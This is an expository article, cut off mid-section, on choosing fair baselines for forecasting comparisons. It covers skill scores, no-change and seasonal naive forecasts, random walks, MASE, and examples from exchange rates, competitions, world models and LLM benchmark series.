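# Fair baselines in forecasting comparisons: no-change forecasts, fixed top-k feature sets and default package settings

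## What is a baseline for, and what makes one fair?

In forecasting research, a baseline is a forecast or model against which researchers compare a new one. Most people who propose a forecasting model run it and a few baselines on the same data, measure how far each forecast is from what happened, and report the difference in error. An error is hard to judge without this comparison. Missing tomorrow's temperature by three degrees is a poor result on a tropical island but a good one in a Canadian spring. A weak baseline can make an ordinary model look like an advance, and the people who built the new model usually choose the baselines, their inputs and their settings.

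### Forecasts, tests and errors

A forecaster predicts a later value of a time series, which is a quantity measured at regular intervals. The horizon is how far ahead that value lies, such as one month or twelve. To judge a model without waiting for the future, researchers pick a past cutoff date, fit the model to the data before that date (the training data) and score its forecasts against the data after it (the test data).

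A single cutoff is a weak test because the errors may reflect whatever happened in that period, such as a Christmas season. The usual remedy is rolling-origin evaluation, in which researchers forecast from several successive cutoffs, each time using only data from before the cutoff. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) explain the method for machine learning readers in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), which compares 24 methods on a marketplace's buyers, uses eight cutoffs three months apart and forecasts the following six months from each.

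Moving the cutoff forward turns old test data into new training data, which makes leakage easy. Leakage means building a forecast with information that nobody would have had when making it. It can be hard to spot. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a model that forecasts one day ahead from summary statistics for the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so staff who work nine to five can use it only for same-day forecasts. Smoothing a whole series before splitting it also causes leakage, because each smoothed training value then contains a little information from the future.

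Most models predict from features, which are input variables such as last month's value, a price or the time of year. Most also have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before fitting, such as how deep a decision tree may grow. Software packages provide default settings for users who choose none. Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the one that does best on validation data, which researchers keep separate from the test data.

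Two error measures are common. The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their sign. The mean squared error averages the squares of the misses, so one miss of eight degrees counts as much as sixteen misses of two. Neither measure shows whether the task was easy, so forecasters also use skill, which the American Meteorological Society defines as accuracy relative to a reference such as chance, the long-run average or no change. The skill score is one minus the model's error divided by the reference forecast's error. A perfect forecast scores 1, one with the same error as the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit.

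The five days of temperatures and forecasts below come from JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a World Meteorological Organization working group. The no-change forecast for each day is the temperature observed the day before, so the forecast for day 2 is −1 °C.

| Day | Observed (°C) | Forecast | Size of miss | No-change forecast | Size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 | −1 | 9 |
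| 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 15 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 5 | 18 | 22 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 18 | 8 |
| Mean | | | 2.8 | | 5.4 |

The skill score is 1 − 2.8/5.4 = 0.48, so the forecasts had about half the error of assuming no change. With squared errors, the means are 8.4 and 37.4 and the score rises to 0.78, because squaring gives more weight to the no-change forecast's two big misses. Without day 2, the absolute-error score falls to 0.33. JWGFVR warn that skill scores are unstable in small samples, and this one covers only five days.

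The choice of reference matters at least as much. Suppose the long-run average for the season is 14 °C, a figure the same guide uses for illustration. A forecaster who said "14" every day would have missed by 3.4 degrees on average, and against that reference the same five forecasts have a skill of only 0.18. According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists generally agree that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, so 0.18 would be the figure to report here. The most accurate naive method depends on how closely a series follows its own recent past.

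### Floor, rival and control

A baseline can serve as a floor, which shows whether a model has learned anything beyond the trivial; a rival, which shows whether the model is the best choice available; or a control, which shows which component causes a gain. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly ask anyone who proposes a deep learning method to compare it with simple models, with the best existing models, and with versions of the method that lack one of its parts.

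A floor should be simple to produce and easy to beat. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) proposes one for yes/no prediction and requires that any developed model should obviously beat it. A forecaster can still lose to a floor. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) retells the case of J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant who forecast tornadoes in 1884. Finley was right 917 times out of 934, or 98.2%. Someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 920 times, or 98.5%. Yet Finley warned of 11 of the 14 tornadoes that came, while the constant forecast would have warned of none. He lost more because the percentage of correct forecasts was a bad measure of success than because he forecast badly.

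Beating a trivial predictor is also weak evidence that a method outperforms stronger baselines. Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from papers in Nature, Science and Cell-family journals, each proposing a deep learning method, and had a language model write a baseline for each under a 30-minute limit and without pretrained models. They scored these baselines on a scale where 0 is a trivial predictor, such as the training average, and 1 is the published method. The median baseline scored 0.955, and on 12 tasks the baselines matched or beat the published result. Some of these baselines were not especially simple (47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library), and the tasks were not specifically about forecasting. Still, comparing the published methods only with the trivial predictor would not have shown how close these baselines came to them.

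A rival has to be something a competent person would otherwise use. Armstrong calls these reasonable alternatives and notes that the method already in use is usually one of them. His example of an unreasonable one comes from a 1990 paper that fitted its own model to 28 observations and the competing model to only two older ones. A rival need not be complicated. Armstrong also cites a 1984 study of 98 annual series of consumer-product sales in which the no-change forecast was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods, so on those series it was both the floor and the rival.

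A control serves the same purpose as the control group in a medical trial, so it should differ from the proposed model in only one respect. Researchers usually get controls from an ablation study, in which they remove components from the full system one at a time, or add them one at a time to a baseline, and measure the change. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the headline number in most papers as a comparison between a bundle of components and a baseline. If most of the gain comes from a well-tuned standard model inside the bundle, the new component contributes little. A good control can forecast very badly. A version of the model without its main idea is no use as a rival, but it shows what that idea contributes. The strongest rival may differ from the new model in many ways, so beating it doesn't show what caused the improvement.

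### Two standards of fairness

Whether a comparison is fair depends on the claim it is meant to support. In *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2018) left every method at its default settings in several of their own comparisons to learn how the methods perform for untrained users. Defaults were the right choice for that purpose, but the same results would be nearly irrelevant to a claim about what experts can achieve. Weber and colleagues do reject tuning a new method extensively while leaving its competitors at their defaults. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) likewise says that researchers who tune their own method extensively should ideally give the baseline the same attention.

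That rule allows two different standards. Under "same treatment for all", every method gets the same inputs, the same number of tuning trials and the same computing time. Under "each at its best", every method gets whatever inputs and settings suit it. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) accepts both. If researchers have code for every method and enough time, they should tune each one for each problem and compare them at peak performance. If that takes too long, a small search for every method is still fair, though probably none will reach its peak. Comparison at default values is the last resort, for when the rivals' code is unavailable.

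The two standards conflict more often than one might expect, because equal treatment can have unequal effects. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) gave AdamW, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, 20 tuning trials in each of two ranges of settings, one narrow and one broad. Both ranges looked reasonable in advance. On one image-recognition task, the typical error was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one. The broad range contained every setting in the narrow one, so it could not have done worse with unlimited trials, but 20 trials were too few to search it well.

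The same nominal budget can be applied differently to different methods. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) gave three automated machine-learning systems the same time budget. Two treated it as a hard limit, but the paper's own system only checked it inside a loop and could run over. A budget may also suit one method and be too small for another. In *SynForecast* (2026), the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season, beat a neural network called NHITS on hourly series. After 1,000 training steps instead of 300, NHITS roughly matched it on the longest histories, with scaled errors of 1.192 against 1.188. The paper therefore attributes its margins to the configurations it ran and draws no conclusion about neural networks in general.

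"Each at its best" is ambiguous unless we specify the error measure. Hewamalage and colleagues have seen papers where researchers score every model by mean absolute error but train only their own model to minimise it. They train the competitors to minimise squared error, so those models may well be at their best on squared error but aren't scored on it.

The other difficulty is the amount of tuning a method needs. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) criticizes an earlier study for considering only the best performance each method could reach and ignoring the tuning needed to reach it. A method that needs a thousand trials to perform well is of little use to someone who can run only ten. A method's best performance also counts only if the researchers could have found the settings for it without the test data. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting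 under interventions, minimal tuning raised the skill of the regression baselines by 7 to 9 points. The researchers had picked the tuned versions by their test scores, though, so they did not treat them as valid baselines and kept the untuned ones for the main results. The tuning changed none of their conclusions.

Treating both methods the same is mostly the right standard for a control, because only one component should change. When the baseline is a rival, it is mostly right to compare each method at its best, since a user choosing between the two would set up either one properly, within some budget. A paper that makes both kinds of claim may need both kinds of comparison. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that decide which features are worth acquiring, has two sets of results for this sort of reason. All methods share a predictor in the first set, and each method uses its own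 in the second if it has one.

Researchers can make a comparison unfair without acting in bad faith. Dahl and colleagues point out that researchers who propose a new training algorithm fully control its baselines and can accidentally handicap them, for instance by picking a training schedule that happens to suit the new algorithm. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) adds that they may unintentionally leave out the best competitors.

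### An invented example: 12% better than the best baseline

In an invented example, a paper forecasts a monthly quantity in each of 200 regions, with 500 candidate features available. Its proposed model uses all 500 and is tuned. The paper compares this model with a no-change forecast and two standard models: a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty that keeps its coefficients small, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Both standard models use the 50 highest-ranked features and their packages' default settings. The paper reports that its model has a 12% lower error than the best baseline.

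The no-change forecast is a floor. The ridge regression and the random forest are rivals, and they are also controls if the paper credits the 12% to its model's design. Each rival differs from the proposed model in method, features and tuning, so the comparison is less fair than the identical treatment of the two rivals makes it look. With two options for each of these three differences, there are eight possible combinations per rival, and the paper covers two of them.

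The 12% could mean any of the following, or several at once:

- The new model gets more out of the same information than a ridge regression or a random forest can.
- The other 450 features carry the gain, and a random forest with all 500 would have done just as well.
- Tuning carries the gain, and an afternoon spent on the random forest's settings would have closed the gap.
- The extra features help only a tuned model. Taking away either the features or the tuning would then wipe out the whole 12%, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.
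- The "best baseline" was the no-change forecast, because both standard models did worse than the floor. In that case the paper has no working rival in it.
- The quantity has a yearly cycle, and repeating last year's value for the same month would have beaten all three baselines.
- The authors ranked the features, or chose their model's settings, with the help of the test months.
- The test period was short or odd. The 200 regions may also rise and fall together, in which case they amount to far fewer than 200 separate tests.
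- The 12% is too low. If most of the 500 features are noise, cutting them to 50 may have helped the ridge regression, and the new model won in spite of the clutter.

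## Why is "no change" the usual reference, and when is it hard to beat?

A no-change forecast is hard to set up badly. It has no parameters to fit and no hyperparameters to tune, so researchers can't weaken it by giving it fewer features, less data or less computing time than their own model. It takes almost no computing time to run, and two teams with the same data will get the same forecasts. *Persistence Floors* (Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman, 2026) uses it as the floor because it fits nothing, although the paper also describes a simple forecast that is more accurate. A no-change forecast adds only one row to a results table, because every model in the table can be compared with the same no-change error.

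A no-change forecast requires almost no choices beyond which value to use as the last one. For exchange rates averaged over a month, *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025) reports better results from copying the end-of-month rate than from copying the month's average.

A no-change forecast is accurate when a series moves little over the horizon, and hard to beat when nobody can predict the moves. The two don't always go together. The time of sunrise barely changes from one day to the next, so copying yesterday's time is accurate, but any almanac does better. Using today's share price as a forecast for next year often gives a large error, yet few people can do better.

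### Random walks

In a random walk without drift, each value is the previous value plus a step whose expected value is zero, whatever has happened before. No forecast made from the series' own past has a lower expected squared error on such a series than the no-change forecast. If the steps average something other than zero, the walk has drift, and the best forecast adds the average step to the last value.

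The proof is short. Let y be the last value, e the coming step and f any forecast made from the past. The next value is y + e, so the forecast misses by e + (y − f). Squaring this and averaging over the possible steps gives

expected squared error = E(e²) + (y − f)²

The cross term, 2e(y − f), averages to zero because e does. E(e²) is the same for every forecaster. The remaining term, (y − f)², is zero if f equals y and positive otherwise, so any departure from the last value adds to the expected squared error.

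A gambler with £17 wins or loses £1 on each toss of a fair coin. The no-change forecast of £17 always misses the next total by £1, so its mean squared error is 1. A forecast of £18 is right half the time and misses by £2 the other half, so its mean squared error is 2, which is 1 plus the square of the £1 departure from no change. Both forecasts have a mean absolute error of £1, so the no-change forecast's advantage here depends on squaring the errors. After 100 tosses, its expected squared error is 100 times as large as after one, but £17 is still the best forecast by that measure.

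A model can still beat no-change on a random walk if it uses information from outside the series, such as advance knowledge of a central bank's decision. It can also win by luck. A researcher who tries twenty models over one short test period will often find one that beats no-change.

Exchange rates and share prices are the standard examples of near-random walks. If traders could tell that a currency would rise next week, they would buy it now, and the price would rise now instead. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) explains that easily predictable movements should therefore largely vanish. *Exchange Rate Predictability in a Changing World* (2014) adds that in models that value a currency by its expected future payoffs, exchange rates are approximately random walks.

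The word "approximately" allows for small gains over no-change. *Movement Prediction-Adjusted Naive Forecast* (Zhang, 2024) starts from the last value and shifts it in the direction that a separate model predicts. The size of the shift depends on how often that model has been right. On eight financial series, this method generally beat no-change when about 55% of the predicted directions were correct.

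The possible gain is small, though. If every step has the same size s and the predicted direction is right with probability p, the best forecast shifts by (2p − 1)s in that direction, which lowers the expected squared error by a fraction (2p − 1)² relative to no-change. At p = 0.55, that is a 1% improvement. Shifting by a full step in the predicted direction would instead give an expected squared error 80% higher than no-change.

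### Series that return to an average

Many series fluctuate around an average. A series is stationary when its average, its variance and its autocorrelation at each lag stay the same over time. For such a series, the error of a no-change forecast depends only on the variance σ² and the autocorrelation ρ between values one horizon apart.

The error of a no-change forecast is the difference between two values of the series. Each value has variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, so the variance of the difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ). Always forecasting the average gives an error equal to the outcome's distance from the average, so the expected squared error is σ².

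With the best weight, a combination of the last value and the average does at least as well as either alone. If the last value has weight w and the average has weight 1 − w, the expected squared error is σ²(1 − 2wρ + w²). This is smallest at w = ρ, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²). Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, examined this combination as a reference for skill scores and noted that it had had little impact on practice.

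The table gives the expected squared errors for σ² = 1.

| ρ | No-change | Average | Best combination | Skill of combination over no-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 37.5% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The no-change forecast beats the average only if ρ is above 0.5. When ρ is zero, it has twice the error of the average, because its error includes the random deviations of both the last value and the outcome. The combination's skill over no-change is (1 − ρ)/2, so it falls from one half at ρ = 0 towards zero as the series becomes more persistent.

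A large win over no-change can therefore mean very little. On a series with ρ = 0.1, always forecasting the average cuts the mean squared error by 44%, so a neural network with a 45% gain may have learned little more than the average. The percentages are smaller in papers that report root mean squared error, where a 50% reduction in mean squared error appears as 29%.

The 12% in the invented example is well inside this range. If its best baseline was the no-change forecast and the errors roughly follow a bell curve, a weighted combination of last month's value and the long-run average would match the 12% on a series with ρ of about 0.55.

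How hard "no change" is to beat can depend on how researchers express the series. Share prices are close to a random walk, so yesterday's price is a strong reference. Daily returns, the percentage changes in those prices, have almost no autocorrelation, so copying yesterday's return has about twice the squared error of forecasting a return of zero. Forecasting a return of zero is the same as forecasting no change in the price. A model that halves the squared error of "no change" on returns may therefore have no skill against "no change" on prices.

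The better simple reference also depends on the horizon. If the autocorrelation is 0.9 after one day and shrinks by the same factor each day, it is 0.53 after six days and 0.48 after seven, so the better reference switches from the no-change forecast to the average within a week. In real series, the autocorrelation may not shrink so regularly. Surazhsky and colleagues work back from published forecasts of the force on a robot and get an autocorrelation of 0.825 at one step and 0.620 at four. Steady shrinkage would have given 0.463 at four steps, and the no-change forecast would have lost to the average there. It actually beat the average, so researchers have to measure the no-change error at every horizon they report.

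All these formulas assume that the average stays constant. Suppose a series has no autocorrelation, so that forecasting the average is ideal, and its level then jumps by two standard deviations. Until the forecaster notices, forecasting the old average gives an expected squared error of 5σ². No-change gives 2σ² once it has one value from the new level to copy. After any jump of more than one standard deviation, copying the last value is the safer choice, even on a series where it is normally a bad one. *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* (2014) likewise describes the last value as quick to respond to such shifts, and the inertia of a long-run average as a liability.

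### An error measure built on no-change

Some researchers build the no-change forecast into the error measure. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the model's mean absolute error on the test data by the mean absolute error of one-step no-change forecasts on the training data.

Suppose sales in the training data are 10, 12, 11, 15 and 14. The absolute changes are 2, 1, 4 and 1, which average 2. A model that misses by 3 on average in the test period has a MASE of 1.5.

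Dividing by a typical change puts series with different units on one scale, so researchers can average over thousands of them. Older measures fail on ordinary data. Percentage errors divide by the observed value, which doesn't work when sales are zero. Dividing each error by the no-change error at the same point doesn't work when two consecutive values are equal. Hyndman and Koehler tried several measures on three real series, including monthly returns on Disney shares and sales of a lubricant, and only MASE worked on all three. MASE fails only if the training series never changes.

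MASE divides a model's test error by the no-change forecast's error in the training period, usually at a shorter horizon, so a score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the model beat no-change on the test data. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, no-change forecasts for the next one to twelve months have an average MASE of about 2.4, so a model that scores 2.2 has beaten them. If the test period is much calmer than the training period, no-change may score 0.6, and a model that scores 0.8 has done worse. Printing the no-change forecast's own MASE on the test data beside the model's solves this problem.

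### Exchange rates, share prices and inflation

The best-known example of models failing to beat a no-change forecast is in Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff's 1983 paper, *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*. They forecast the dollar's rate against the pound, the mark, the yen and a basket of currencies, one to twelve months ahead. No-change did as well as any of their economic or statistical models. The economic models needed future values of inputs such as interest rates, and Meese and Rogoff supplied the values that actually occurred. This leakage gave the economic models an unfair advantage and would have made a win suspect, but they still didn't beat no-change.

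Economists have tried for four decades to overturn the result. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* reports modest successes, but says statistical models have struggled to beat the random walk reliably. *Exchange Rate Predictability in a Changing World* cites one success, by Molodtsova and Papell, whose results may change with the forecast window. It also describes a possible cause, which is that the relationship between exchange rates and the economy changes over time, partly because traders keep shifting their attention from one economic variable to another. A model fitted to one decade can therefore be wrong about the next. A no-change forecast avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a fitted relationship.

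Machine learning hasn't made no-change much easier to beat for prices in large markets. Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025), in *Mind the Naive Forecast!*, tested methods ranging from exponential smoothing, which averages past values with more weight on recent ones, to several kinds of neural network. No method consistently beat no-change on exchange rates and stock prices, but many beat it significantly on consumer-style price indices and other macroeconomic price series, which are more predictable. The machine learning models also lost more accuracy than the statistical ones on the volatile series.

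Beck and colleagues criticize machine learning studies that test new methods on such volatile data and compare them mostly with other complex models. If a study ranks ten networks on exchange rates and none of them reliably beats a forecast that repeats the last value, the ranking may only reflect how much noise each network adds.

Some financial data are at least partly predictable. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026) tested about a dozen methods, each forecasting a series from its own past, on shares, bonds, currencies, commodities, options and more. Returns were nearly unforecastable for every family of methods, but machine learning and hybrid methods had additional forecasting power on indicators of banks' condition and on basis spreads, which are gaps between closely related prices. These series are not simply prices that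 traders would bid up or down until the pattern vanished.

Inflation is a less clear-cut case. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian tested models that forecast US inflation from unemployment and similar measures. They compared these models with a no-change forecast, which assumed that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. No version of the models was more accurate over about 15 years of data.

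James Stock and Mark Watson later found, in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (2008), that Phillips curve forecasts are sometimes better and sometimes worse than a good forecast from inflation's own past. Their earlier paper, *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007), found that forecast errors had shrunk since the mid-1980s while a simple model had become harder to beat. When inflation becomes less volatile, every forecaster's errors fall. If most of the variation that disappears was predictable, a more complex model also has less left to predict.

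### Human experts and company forecasts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found no area in which experts clearly outperformed crude extrapolation from the past. He had collected forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts. Many of the questions were about whether something would stay as it was, go up or go down.

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments for social scientists. In the first, 86 teams received past data on topics such as life satisfaction and political polarization and forecast them month by month for a year. In the second, 120 teams did so after a six-month update. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple historical averages, random walks or straight-line trends. Teams that used simpler models and relied on past data did better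 than the others, which is some evidence that the others lost accuracy by adding too much to the past values.

Company forecasts have a similar record. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites an analysis by Steve Morlidge in which half the forecasts that several businesses used to decide how much to make or stock were no more accurate than no-change forecasts. An analysis of about 147,000 company demand forecasts in Foresight (2025), a journal for forecasting practitioners, describes one source of avoidable error. Staff often adjusted the computer's figures because of irrelevant information, which significantly reduced accuracy, especially when the adjustments were upward.

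The same issue of the journal has the results of VN1, a 2024 competition to forecast online sellers' weekly sales. More than 250 people or teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of item and location. The score added the total size of the misses to the overall bias, both as a percentage of total sales, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Winning entry | 46.4% |
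| No-change | 50.7% |
| Average of the last 12 weeks | 80.5% |

Only a few competitors beat the no-change forecast. One competitor tried several models, found that copying the last week was more accurate than most of them, submitted that forecast and came twelfth. The winners combined a popular decision-tree method with two statistical methods.

Nicolas Vandeput, who organised the competition, attributes the strength of no-change to the timing of the test. The sales data ended on January 1 and the forecasts started a week later. A 12-week average included the busy weeks before Christmas, so it predicted too many sales for the new year. No-change used only the last week of data, which came after most of the rush. Vandeput thinks no-change would have done much worse against the average if the test had begun a few weeks later. He advises against using no-change as a benchmark because it is usually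 too easy to beat.

The winners' score was 8% lower than that of the no-change forecast and 42% lower than that of the 12-week moving average, the official benchmark Vandeput supplied. A paper that used only the moving average as a baseline would have reported the 42% improvement. All the final forecasts started from one date, so we can't tell from VN1 alone how often results like these occur.

### When copying looks like learning

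When data change very little from one step to the next, copying the last value can score so well that a poor model looks excellent. Surazhsky and colleagues encountered this problem with a world model, a neural network that predicts what an agent such as a robot will observe next. In many world models, an encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a predictor forecasts the next list rather than the next picture itself.

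Their own model, for a simulated navigation task, explained 97.94% of the variance in the numbers it was predicting, while copying the previous numbers explained 99.62%. The model's squared error was therefore 5.4 times that of copying.

"Variance explained" is a skill score with the average as its reference. On stationary data, a no-change forecast scores 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between consecutive observations. Consecutive observations in a simulation are nearly identical, so ρ and the score are both close to 1, regardless of the predictor being tested. Surazhsky and colleagues call this score the persistence floor and propose that researchers report "lift", which for variance explained is the skill score with no-change as the reference.

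One research team has not released its own model, so it measured the floor set by a no-change forecast on four public world models in up to three simulated environments. The no-change forecast explained more than half of the variance in 28 of the 38 combinations of model, environment and scoring method.

The score depends heavily on how researchers compute it. These models typically divide a picture into patches, and some patches always look different from others, for example because they show a wall. If the variance in the denominator includes these permanent differences, copying gets credit for reproducing them. In a maze environment, copying explained 98% of the variance by one calculation, but when the patches were averaged first, it scored −0.33, which is worse than predicting the average. Changing only the denominator moved an untrained predictor's score from 0.54 to −0.57 on the same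 predictions. Its lift was −28.39 both times, because the denominator cancels when the reference is another forecast of the same targets.

Every trained public model beat copying on the visual part of its predictions. But one of them, JEPA-WM, did worse than copying at predicting the agent's own physical state in one environment, scoring 0.956 against 0.979. Surazhsky and colleagues haven't found the cause and can't rule out a fault in their own test code.

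They also added a no-change row to a published results table. The table comes from the paper that introduced DINO-WM, one of the four models, and compares it with four other methods by how different each predicted picture looked from the true next one. In a task where an agent pushes a block, DINO-WM scored 0.007 (lower is better), the other methods scored between 0.039 and 0.063, and copying the previous frame scored 0.035. DINO-WM beat copying comfortably, but none of the other four methods beat it on that measure. In a second environment, three of the four beat it.

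The rival methods' results are open to some doubt. The closest one could have scored worse than the no-change forecast because of noise in a single batch of test data. A method that turns its predictions back into pictures may also score worse than a sharp copy of the last picture because its own are slightly blurred, even if it predicted the movement well. Surazhsky and colleagues also had not planned this comparison in advance.

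Papers often leave out the comparison with a trivial forecast. In a check of 20 recent papers on world models, 14 reported a number for prediction quality. One of the 14 compared it with a trivial forecast, two mentioned that the number is hard to interpret, and 11 did neither.

Lift is unstable when the floor is very close to 1, because the copy's error is then nearly zero and a small change in the model's error changes the lift a lot. A researcher could also inflate lift by having the encoder include something that changes quickly but predictably, such as a step counter. Copying would get the counter wrong every time, and the model would get it right without having learned anything about the environment. The weighted combination of last value and average is a stricter reference, and Surazhsky and colleagues recommend trying it next.

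### Benchmark scores as a series

Developers usually summarise a language model's ability as its average score on a fixed set of test questions. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) point out in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that people read this average as a forecast of how the model will do on new questions. This forecast is in effect the long-run average, which no-change beats when ρ is above 0.5.

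They ran 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated questions, on subjects such as patents, court cases and software vulnerabilities. The models stayed fixed while the questions changed. They scored each model by year and, for ten of the datasets, by month, and then forecast the next score from the earlier ones. They repeated the monthly test with published results for 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that its maintainers kept adding to. The table gives mean absolute errors in points on a scale of 0 to 100. Chronos-2 is a time series foundation model, which is trained on many other series and forecasts new ones without further training.

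| Forecast | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| No-change | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

No-change beat the average by 35% on yearly scores, 20% on monthly scores and 45% on LiveCodeBench. On yearly scores, Chronos-2 improved on no-change by only 3%, and on LiveCodeBench no forecast beat it. On the monthly scores of the other datasets, every other forecast in the table except the average beat no-change, and even exponential smoothing had a 21% lower error. This is probably partly because a month has fewer questions than a year, so each monthly score contains more chance variation, much of which smoothing averages out but no-change copies into its forecast.

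A lower error didn't always lead to better decisions. Thomas and colleagues also used each forecast to choose the model that would do best in the next period. With monthly scores, no-change led to worse choices than the plain average, even though no-change had a 20% lower error. Much of that advantage came from predicting months in which the questions were harder or easier for every model, which doesn't help in choosing between them. Without the errors that all 19 models shared, the advantage shrank from 20% to 3%. Chronos-2 kept a 23% advantage over the average and led to better choices.

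## When is the no-change forecast the wrong reference?

The no-change forecast uses only the latest value of a series. It is the wrong reference when an equally simple rule makes better use of the same data. The better rule depends on the series, the horizon and how researchers score the forecasts.

### Seasons and trends

Solar panels produce nothing at midnight, so a no-change forecast made at midnight predicts no power at noon. The seasonal naive forecast uses the value from noon the day before. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a benchmark of mostly industrial data. The no-change forecast had 2.05 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast on electricity use and 1.74 times on solar power. These averages include daily and weekly data, on which the two forecasts were identical, so the gap was larger on hourly and finer data.

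The choice of reference changes how good a model looks. The foundation model Chronos-2 had 32% less error on electricity use than the seasonal naive forecast, which works out to 67% less than the no-change forecast.

Someone has to choose the season length for a seasonal naive forecast. Haugland and colleagues use a season for their industrial data only when a physical or calendar cycle applies, shows up in the data and fits into the history that the models receive. Otherwise they use the no-change forecast. For data from one small power grid, they use a daily season at two-minute and five-minute resolution but not at ten-second resolution, because a day then contains 8,640 readings and the models receive at most 4,096.

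The seasonal naive forecast can be too weak as well, because it copies last year's noise along with the seasonal pattern. Suppose a monthly series is a fixed yearly pattern plus independent noise with variance v. Using last year's value for the same month gives an expected squared error of 2v, half from last year's noise and half from this year's. Averaging the same month over k years lowers this to v(1 + 1/k), which is 1.2v with five years of data. A model could therefore cut the seasonal naive forecast's squared error by 40% by learning only the average for each month.

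For a series with a steady trend, the usual simple reference is the drift forecast, which adds the average past step once for every period ahead. Let the true average step be d, the standard deviation of the steps s, the horizon h and the number of past steps n. On a random walk with drift, the expected squared errors are

no-change: hs² + h²d²

drift forecast: hs² + h²s²/n

The first term, the unpredictable part, is the same for both forecasts. The no-change forecast's error also includes the whole trend, while the drift forecast's includes only the error in estimating the trend. The drift forecast is better if n is greater than (s/d)². If the average step is a tenth of the standard deviation, that takes more than 100 past steps. A trend of that size accounts for only 1% of the no-change forecast's squared error one step ahead but half of it 100 steps ahead, so leaving out the drift forecast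 usually matters little at short horizons.

### Long horizons

The autocorrelation of most stationary series shrinks with the horizon, and once it falls below 0.5, forecasting the average beats forecasting no change. Meteorologists call a forecast of the average "climatology". *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) includes two versions, one computed from all dates and one for each calendar week. The table gives root mean squared errors, in degrees, for temperature about 1.5 km above sea level.

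| Forecast | Three days ahead | Five days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | 4.23 | 4.56 |
| Average of all dates | 5.51 | 5.51 |
| Average for the calendar week | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Simple neural network | 2.87 | 3.37 |
| European weather centre's physical model | 1.36 | 2.03 |

The average of all dates is less accurate than no-change because it mixes summer with winter, but the weekly average beats no-change at both horizons. Five days ahead, the neural network's error was 26% below no-change but only 4% below the weekly average, so most of its apparent skill amounted to accounting for the time of year. Rasp and colleagues conclude that a useful forecast has to beat both no-change and the weekly average.

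The better reference also differs between variables in the same dataset. For temperature two metres above the ground, no-change still had a lower error than the weekly average at three days (3.00 against 3.19), but a higher one at five (3.27 against 3.19). For rainfall at three days, the squared error of no-change was 1.87 times that of the average of all dates, close to the factor of two expected for a series that is uncorrelated over time.

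An air-pollution study shows that the choice of test period can also matter a lot. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, forecast the daily concentration of small airborne particles in Elche, Spain, one to seven days ahead. They first trained XGBoost on data from 2017–2022 and tested it on 2023. XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its skill over no-change was between 0.23 and 0.30 at every horizon.

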